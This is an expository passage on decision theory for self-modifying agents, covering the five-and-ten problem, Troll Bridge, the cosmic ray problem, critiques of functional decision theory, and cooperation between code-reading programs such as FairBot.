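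A causal theorist can explain why a CDT agent's preferences change in Newcomb's problem, because the agent loses its influence over the box when the predictor makes the forecast. The buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday. He just treats his own act as an ordinary event on Monday and as a free choice on Tuesday. Letting him edit himself on Monday wouldn't help, because CDT's preferred successor ignores predictions made before the edit and would still buy a box.

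The seller needs only slightly more than 50% accuracy, which weakens the reply that a rational buyer would be too unpredictable to exploit. If she is right 51% of the time and uses $2.02 instead of $3, a CDT buyer still expects to gain at least a cent, but the seller gains about a cent on average. A program whose code she has read can be unpredictable only if it has a source of randomness she can't foresee.

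If the buyer does have a suitable coin, he can choose a box at random and gain $0.50 on average. Standard CDT permits this only when the boxes tie, and never requires it. The seller can also adapt by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomize. No option is then ratifiable. If he knows he will randomize, he should buy nothing, and if he knows he will buy nothing, he should buy a box, since both are probably full.

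Other repairs change more of the theory. A CDT agent that chose one policy for both days would not pay on Monday, because buying nothing costs less, but it would still lose money on average when offered only the boxes. The buyer could instead consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. For each box, one of these distributions makes it probably empty, so he would decline both, but he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer therefore need not lose money to the seller, although Oesterheld and Conitzer regard their example as devastating for standard CDT.

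Demski argues in *Dutch-Booking CDT* that a bookmaker can profit more generally, by trading with a CDT agent before and during its decision. This requires an act whose causal value differs from its value conditional on the agent doing it. The argument doesn't apply to acts with zero probability, and the agent loses less money when the act is less likely.

### Five dollars or ten

An agent that can read its own code may have trouble predicting itself even if nobody else is predicting it. In the five-and-ten problem, it can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent $A$ that knows its own code and the code of its world. It looks for a proof of a statement of the form

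$$(A = 5 \rightarrow U = x) \;\wedge\; (A = 10 \rightarrow U = y)$$

where $U$ is the money it gets. If it finds such a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The world simply pays out the bill that the agent takes, so it seems that the agent should never find a reason to take the $5.

But it does if it has enough time to search. Let $P$ be the statement "if $A = 5$ then $U = 5$, and if $A = 10$ then $U = 0$".

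1. Suppose that the agent's proof system proves $P$. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. It doesn't take the $10. In formal logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
4. So if the system proves $P$, then $P$ is true. The system can carry out this argument itself, and by Löb's theorem it therefore proves $P$.

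The agent finds a proof of $P$ and takes the $5. Every step is valid, and $P$ is true. Its mistake is to treat the second half of $P$ as information about what it would get by taking the $10, when that half is true only because it takes the $5. More thought won't correct it, because there is no false statement to discover. An agent that judged edits the same way would also see no benefit in rewriting itself to take the $10.

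The result depends partly on the agent's design, because the agent takes the $10 by default and the $5 in response to a proof. An agent that looked for short proofs first, and then took whichever bill its proofs favoured, would quickly prove that each bill is worth its face value. In a more complicated world, however, the shortest proof may again be misleading, because misleading proofs don't get much longer as the world gets harder to analyse.

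Ordinary conditional probability doesn't give the right answer either. If the agent knows it will take the $5, then taking the $10 has probability zero, and its expected utility conditional on taking the $10 is undefined (0/0). Some doubt about the situation may not help, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake within that 95%.

### Acting against proofs about oneself

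One remedy, called the chicken rule, is for the agent to take any action it proves it won't take. Suppose the agent's system proved that taking the $10 pays nothing. It can also prove that taking the $10 pays $10, so it could prove that the agent won't take the $10. Under the rule, the agent would then take the $10, and the system could verify this, contradicting itself. A consistent system therefore never proves that taking the $10 pays nothing, and with enough time the agent proves that each bill pays its face value.

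The rule was easier to justify for idealised provers that prove everything their theorems imply. Garrabrant points out in the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018) that a limited prover might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever proving "I take the $5". This wouldn't trigger the rule, but the Löbian argument could still work.

The agent must also watch for proofs that are about itself but don't mention it. In Garrabrant's example, the agent has a twin with the same code, and both get nothing if one takes a $5 bill and the other takes a $10 bill. The agent ignores proofs about its own choice, and takes the $5 if its remaining proofs conflict. Let $p$ be its chance of taking the $10. If the twins always take the same bill, its expected payoff is $5 + 5p$. If its twin takes the $5, its expected payoff is $5 - 5p$. The agent can prove both formulas by Löb's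 theorem. They conflict, so it and its twin both take the $5, which makes the proofs possible.

Troll Bridge, which Demski presented in 2019, is a harder case. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay where it is, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses and its proof system is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge, and crossing is worth −10 instead. The agent follows the chicken rule, so it crosses if it proves that it won't. If it finds no such proof, it stays if it proves that crossing is worth −10, and otherwise crosses.

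Let $B$ be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and suppose the system proves $B$. The agent can then cross only if the system also proves that the agent won't cross. If the agent does cross, the system can also prove that it crosses, so the system is inconsistent. The troll then blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10. So if the system proves $B$, then $B$ is true. By Löb's theorem, the system therefore proves $B$, and the agent doesn't cross.

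If the system is consistent, the troll is harmless and the agent gives up 10 unnecessarily. The chicken rule contributes to this mistake. Once the agent has proved $B$, it concludes that it could still cross only by triggering the rule, which would mean its reasoning had broken down.

According to a comment on Garrabrant's work, agents with an oracle for provability don't need the chicken rule in the five-and-ten problem. This suggests that the problem comes partly from searching for proofs with limited resources. Real agents always have limited resources, so they can't avoid the problem this way.

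### The cosmic ray problem

An agent that is uncertain about its hardware gives every action some probability, but this uncertainty can also make it give an action the wrong value. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent must take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of making it do the opposite of what it would have done. If that happens, the agent must spend $1,000 on a check-up or repair.

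Suppose the agent is an EDT agent that normally takes the $1. Let $q$ be the chance that a ray makes it take the $100, and $e$ the chance that it takes the $100 as a deliberate experiment. Conditional on its taking the $100, a ray was responsible with probability $q/(q+e)$, so it expects

$$E(u \mid \text{takes \$100}) = 100 - 1000\,\frac{q}{q+e}$$

dollars. Taking the $1 is worth about $1, since the agent nearly always does that in good health. Taking the $100 looks better only if $q/(q+e)$ is below 0.099, which requires $e$ to be more than about 9.1 times $q$.

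| Chance of experimenting | Apparent value of taking the $100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$900 |
| $q$ | −$400 |
| 9$q$ | $0 |
| 10$q$ | $9 |
| 99$q$ | $90 |

If the agent doesn't experiment enough, it keeps taking the $1 because it would take the $100 only if something had gone wrong. That is true because it keeps taking the $1. A habit of taking the $100 also sustains itself, since taking the $100 is then no sign of damage, while taking the $1 may well be. As with the friend in Aleppo, the agent's starting expectation can determine which habit it ends up with.

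CDT and UDT agents take the $100 from the start, because choosing it doesn't cause a cosmic ray to strike. An EDT agent that could edit itself beforehand would pay up to $99 to become an agent that takes the $100, unless it also believes that only a ray could make it edit itself. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the conditional probability reflects what would lead the agent to take the $100, when it should reflect only what would follow from taking it.

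### Finding out by experiment

Logical inductors don't avoid these mistakes by themselves. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant describes an inductor that faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly. One trader holds most of the market's money and makes conditional bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The agent never takes it, so the bets are void and the trader never loses money.

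If the agent occasionally takes each bill at random, the trader loses its bets. The agent then learns to take the $10 on all but a small proportion of rounds. It must not be able to predict when it will experiment. Otherwise, as Demski and Garrabrant note, it could treat experiments as a separate case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. They suggest a rule much like the chicken rule, under which an agent that is too sure of its next action takes a different one.

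Experiments can be harmful, and an agent that tries shutting itself off can't learn from the result. In the cosmic ray problem, experiments must also be more than nine times as common as the faults that rays cause. If rays affect the choice once in a million rounds, the agent has to experiment about once in 110,000. That costs little when the experiment is taking $100, but a driver who had to test swerving off a mountain road that often would soon crash.

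*Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes two kinds of robots. Half are smoke-lovers, which gain 10 from smoking, and the others lose 1. A hunter destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and the robot loses 100. The robots use their utilities to choose, but can't otherwise find out which kind they are. If they follow EDT, a smoke-lover avoids smoking because smoking would be evidence that it is a smoke-lover and will be destroyed.

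Suppose every robot smokes as an experiment 1% of the time. If smoke-lovers never smoked outside these experiments, smoking would reveal nothing, and they would prefer to smoke. If they always smoked, smoking would be a sure sign of doom, and they would prefer not to. They settle on smoking 1.5% of the time. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, so a smoke-lover values smoking at 10 − 60 = −50, about the same as not smoking. Smoke-lovers therefore give up nearly all the pleasure of smoking to avoid evidence about a fate they can't change.

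A more basic difficulty is that an experiment shows only what happens when an agent acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard. If the interviewer is an excellent judge of character but can't foresee experiments, stealing may benefit the applicant as a rare experiment, but an applicant who stole habitually wouldn't be hired because the interviewer would foresee it.

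In Garrabrant's version of the five-and-ten problem with a predictor, the agent earns more for being predicted to take the $5 than it could gain by taking the $10 instead. Suppose it keeps the bill it takes and also receives $100 times the inductor's probability that it would take the $5. An agent that nearly always takes the $5 gets about $105 a round. When it tries the $10 unpredictably, it gets about $110, so it learns to take the $10. The inductor learns this too, and the agent's income falls to about $10. If a stronger predictor could foresee the experiments, the agent would get only $10 when it tried the $10, so it would learn to keep taking the $5.

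### Trembling hands and conditional oracles

An agent could imagine a small chance of taking each action, rather than actually experimenting, and see what happens to its estimates as that chance shrinks to zero. Game theorists use a similar idea, known as the trembling hand, to exclude strategies that make sense only if nobody ever makes a mistake. The agent's method works in the five-and-ten problem. However small the chance of taking the $10, the payoff when the agent takes it is $10, so the limit is also $10.

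In the cosmic ray problem, the apparent value of the $100 depends only on the ratio of $e$ to $q$, so its limit depends on which chance shrinks faster. If both shrink at the same rate from equal values, the apparent value stays at −$400. The limit is $100 if the chance of a ray goes to zero first, and −$900 if the chance of a harmless slip does. Someone still has to decide which kind of slip the agent should imagine, which is the judgment the method was meant to replace.

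A conditional oracle is an idealised device that builds such limits into the agent's beliefs. It gives conditional probabilities even when the condition has probability zero, by using nearby oracles that give the condition a small positive probability. An EDT agent with a conditional oracle can take the $10 without experimenting. However, no computer could implement the full device, and the nearby oracles may be wrong about programs that consult them. The agent may therefore be relying on slightly false descriptions of itself.

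Even harmless slips can lead an agent to the wrong policy. In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant argued that giving an agent private randomness that affects only its action effectively gives it CDT. In Newcomb's problem, a slip that the predictor can't foresee is unrelated to what is in the opaque box, so an agent that judged its options by such slips would take both boxes. If it could edit itself before the prediction, it would want to stop judging its options by these slips.

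## Small differences between two agents' code

A UDT agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself because the same algorithm determines both moves. Agents that can edit themselves may not stay exact copies for long. If one adopts a faster sorting routine or fixes a rounding error, it is unclear whether the two still run the same algorithm, and therefore whether they still have this reason to cooperate.

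### When two systems compute the same function

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in 2017, depends on the answer. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) later defended it in a philosophy journal. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. It imagines changing the output and everything that depends on it, while holding the rest of the world fixed.

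*Functional Decision Theory* explains this dependence with calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world don't affect each other, but both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048 because their answers depend on the same sum. Their colours have no such connection, even if both happen to be pink. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems computing the same function "subjunctively depend" on it. A predictor with an accurate model of an agent computes the agent's function, so an FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. A gene that causes both smoking and cancer doesn't compute that function, so the agent smokes.

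In one version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and its twin get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An FDT agent that regards its twin as computing the same function compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. If it regarded the twin's choice as unrelated to its own, it would defect, because that pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does.

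The dependence need not be perfect. Even if one of two calculators might be faulty, the other's answer is still a good guide to what it will show. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that flaws in a predictor's model weaken the dependence without ending it. However, their formal theory takes as given a graph of what depends on the agent's function. They say that working out this graph from observation may be the largest open problem for FDT.

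### A series of nearly identical cases

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines a series of Newcomb problems. In the first, a simple physical process, something like a gene, both inclines people to take one box and determines whether the opaque box is full. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. The process becomes slightly more sophisticated in each later case. By the last, it amounts to a predictor working through the agent's reasoning, and FDT recommends taking one box. A tiny physical change somewhere in the series must therefore reverse FDT's recommendation, which MacAskill finds implausible.

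He also describes a case in which the process stays the same, but a person observes it and fills the box for anyone the process inclines to take one box. He assumes FDT would now recommend taking one box, because somebody is making predictions.

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* denies this. Someone who only looks at a gene isn't computing the agent's decision function, so an FDT agent still takes both boxes. It also takes both if the predictor relies on nationality, having noticed that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. On this view, a process matters only if it depends on the same function as the agent, however closely it resembles the agent.

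That deals with the observer, but one can rebuild the series so that the degree of dependence varies. Suppose the first predictor copies one line of the agent's code and guesses the rest, the second copies two lines, and so on up to a complete copy. Nothing in the defence determines where in this series the advice should change.

MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one wouldn't. The two calculators compute different things if the sign has its usual meaning, but they compute the same thing in different notation if people in that country read the sign the other way round.

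*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that both calculators work out the same sum, and the foreign one then does something extra, however people read its display. But sharing part of a calculation isn't enough to justify cooperating. Suppose an agent's twin computes the same function and then does the opposite of what it returns. With the earlier payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one defects, the agent gets 0 if its function returns "cooperate" and 3 if it returns "defect". So it should defect, whether or not the two algorithms are called the same, and to work this out it needs to know how the twin's act varies with its own.

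This makes the choice of labels less important, but MacAskill also objects that, on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to compute the same function as an FDT agent, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing with its choice. Demski replied that other decision theories face similar problems, as EDT does when a program can prove too much about its own actions.

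### Slightly different problems

According to Schwarz in *On Functional Decision Theory*, an FDT agent evaluates an act by supposing that FDT in general recommends that act in its situation, and so that every FDT agent in the same situation would do it. This supposition is mathematically false for all but one act, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to reason from a false supposition of this kind. Schwarz also asks whether FDT's recommendation in a slightly different problem would stay the same under the supposition.

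This matters even if two agents have identical code. Suppose a typing error in one twin's instructions gives the reward for mutual cooperation as $1,000,001. The twins now face different problems. If each holds fixed what FDT recommends in the other's problem, each defects and gets $1,000. If each lets that recommendation vary along with its own, both cooperate. But Schwarz points out that an agent will then sometimes choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. FDT needs some account of which problems are similar enough for its recommendations in them to vary together.

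In Schwarz's main counterexample, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might never have been born. Suppose a childless life is worth 50 to him, a miserable one 10 and not existing 0, and let $p$ be the probability that his father's choice depended on the same function as his own. Having children is worth 10 and not having them is worth 50 × (1 − $p$), so FDT recommends having children if $p$ is above 0.8. Schwarz finds this absurd, since the man already exists and having children would only make his life worse.

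Schwarz would rather build cooperative agents by changing what they care about. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each twin serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that twin goes free and the other serves ten years. A CDT agent that cares equally about both sentences compares the total years served. If the other twin stays silent, the total is 2 years if the agent stays silent and 10 if it confesses. If the other twin confesses, the total is 10 either way. Silence is never worse by this measure, however different the twins' code is. But if the other twin is selfish, it would confess and leave the silent agent to serve ten years.

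### How similarity changes the value of cooperating

EDT doesn't have to decide whether two programs are the same. In the game where each agent can pay $1 to send the other $10, Finnveden measures the link between them by how much the agent's choice raises the probability of the other's matching choice:

$$d = P(\text{other sends} \mid \text{I send}) - P(\text{other sends} \mid \text{I don't send})$$

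Sending is worth $10d − 1$ dollars more than not sending, so an EDT agent sends when $d$ is above 0.1. The threshold depends on the payoffs, and is 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, which corresponds to the 75% match rate given earlier.

Suppose two agents start as exact copies with $d = 1$, and each edit to one of them has a 5% chance of making its choice unrelated to the other's. After $n$ edits, $d$ is $0.95^n$.

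| Edits | $d$ | Gain from sending | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | $9.00 | Send |
| 10 | 0.60 | $4.99 | Send |
| 20 | 0.36 | $2.58 | Send |
| 30 | 0.21 | $1.15 | Send |
| 44 | 0.105 | $0.05 | Send |
| 45 | 0.099 | −$0.01 | Don't send |

The advice still changes at a single edit, but at that point the choice makes almost no difference. Any rule that picks the best option has thresholds like this. The fruit grower covers her trees when the chance of frost is above 20%, and near 20% her choice hardly matters. By contrast, if a rule treated the two agents as the same up to some edit and as unrelated afterwards, a single edit would change the value of sending from $9 to −$1.

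MacAskill's series of cases is therefore a serious objection to an all-or-nothing version of FDT. An FDT agent can avoid the jump by assigning a probability that the other agent's choice depends on its own function. But it still needs an account of what this dependence is, which Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge is an open problem. EDT avoids this problem by counting every correlation, including the one between smoking and a gene.

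Real edits also weaken the link by different amounts. Changing a comment leaves $d$ at 1, while inserting a single "not" could make it −1. An agent may therefore want to compare code before it decides. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that the other agent is still an exact copy, and that otherwise their choices are unrelated. Then $d$ is 0.05 and the agent won't send. If both can find out for $0.10 whether their code matches, a policy of checking and sending only after a match is worth 0.05 × $9 − $0.10 = $0.35. Finnveden argues that when the links are symmetrical, EDT agents will pay for evidence like this if it is cheap enough and could change their decision.

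### Programs that read each other's code

Programs that can read each other's code before they act don't have to guess how similar they are in order to cooperate. The simplest approach is to cooperate only with an opponent whose code is identical. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such a program, now known as CliqueBot, in 2004. It needs almost no computing power, since it only compares two texts. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and no opponent can exploit them. But as Levine notes, CliqueBot defects against a program that does the same thing but is formatted differently, so a single extra space is enough to prevent cooperation.

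FairBot instead cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate, because Löb's theorem guarantees that each can find the proof it needs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barász et al., 2014) showed that this works even if the programs are written in different programming languages or use different proof systems. The argument doesn't rely on the programs having the same code, so it still holds when they are reformatted or rewritten. FairBot also can't be exploited as long as its proof system proves only true statements about what programs do.

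The original FairBot may search for a proof forever. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) limits it to proofs of at most $k$ symbols and shows that two such programs still cooperate if $k$ is large enough. The required size of $k$ is unknown, and Levine lists finding an explicit value as an open problem. The search also takes an enormous amount of computation. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are more than $10^{130}$ strings of 100 symbols, and useful proofs may be far longer.

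For this reason, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used the proof assistant Lean to prove what limited programs would do instead of running their searches. They confirmed that FairBot cooperates with itself, and worked out how it plays against a reversed program, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. The reversed program is FairBot with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout its code. Swapping the words in any proof gives an equally long proof, so whenever one program's search succeeds, the other's does too. The two must therefore act in opposite ways. Since FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, FairBot defects and the reversed program cooperates. Although the reversed program cooperates by default, with a large enough limit it defects against its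 own copy, because Löb's theorem supplies a proof of mutual defection.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which the more successful of eight programs became more common. Every starting population they sampled ended in full cooperation. This result assumes answers to unsolved questions about proof length, which affect two of the matchups. If the opposite answers are correct, about 96% of the populations reach full cooperation.

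Caspar Oesterheld proposed a version in 2019 that uses simulation instead of proof. The program runs its opponent's code and copies the result. Two programs that always did this would simulate each other forever, so each occasionally cooperates without simulating, say 1% of the time. When two of them meet, the chain of simulations ends after an average of 100 runs with a program that cooperates without simulating, and each program above it copies that choice. A program that always defects against it gets cooperation only 1% of the time, so it earns 1.02 on average, compared with 2 for cooperating.

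Because this program checks only what its opponent does, formatting and most changes in method don't affect it. But it is sensitive to how often its opponent simulates it. If one of the two programs is edited to run every simulation twice as a check, each simulation of that program usually starts two more, and the number of unfinished runs tends to grow. The unedited program would fail to finish about 98% of the time. A time limit would stop this, but each program would then need a rule for what to do when time runs out. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer later established which equilibria simulation-based programs can reach, in work that Levine cites.

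### Edits that cost an agent the cooperation of others

An agent in a population of CliqueBots loses the others' cooperation if it makes any edit they can see. Suppose a faster routine would save it 0.05 per game without changing how it treats any opponent that hasn't read its code. After the edit, it would get 1 instead of 2 against each unedited copy, so the edit is worthwhile only if fewer than 5% of its opponents are unedited copies. If all the copies made the same edit at once, they would go on cooperating and each would gain 0.05. An EDT agent that expects its copies to decide as it does would make the edit, but a CDT agent that expects them to stay as they are would not.

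FairBot tolerates many more edits, but a clause that never takes effect may still stop it from cooperating. Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot easily proves that the program will cooperate, so it cooperates too. An edit could add a clause that makes the program defect if it can prove, within $k$ symbols, that its opponent is the reversed program. The clause does nothing against FairBot, which isn't the reversed program. But to predict cooperation, FairBot must now prove, also within $k$ symbols, that the other program's search will fail.

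A proof of that kind can be longer than the limit. For example, suppose a program searches within the limit for a proof that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If the search succeeded, the program would cooperate, and the proof would be wrong. So in a sound proof system the search fails and the program defects, although no proof that it defects fits within the limit. Duclaux and colleagues could not determine whether FairBot finds the proof it needs about the program with the extra clause. If it doesn't, that program loses FairBot's cooperation because of the clause, even though it still cooperates with FairBot.

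The loss can also be gradual. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes programs that receive only a noisy measure of how different they are, and cooperate if it is below a threshold. The measure is the gap between their thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose each program gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both thresholds are 1, the programs always cooperate and each gets 3. If one program lowers its threshold to 0.9, it cooperates 80% of the time and its partner 90%, so its average payoff falls to 2.9. If it instead raises its threshold to 1.1, it still always cooperates, but its partner cooperates only 90% of the time, so its average payoff falls to 2.7.

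These programs can cooperate only because each can detect changes in the other's behaviour. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each side can always change what its program does without the other detecting it, and neither randomises its choice of program, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. A program that tests its opponent on sample problems can miss such a change if someone can edit the opponent to defect only on the real problem.

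Opponents who read code also break the fairness assumptions behind the theorems on updateless agents, because a real edit and a pretended one no longer have the same payoff. When the only effect of an edit is to lose cooperation, this difference gives an agent a reason to keep its rule. But Duclaux and colleagues also study a program that defects against FairBot's exact code and cooperates with everyone else. FairBot gets 1 against this program if the limit is large enough for the program to recognise it. FairBot would get at least 2 if it changed a single comment in its own code.
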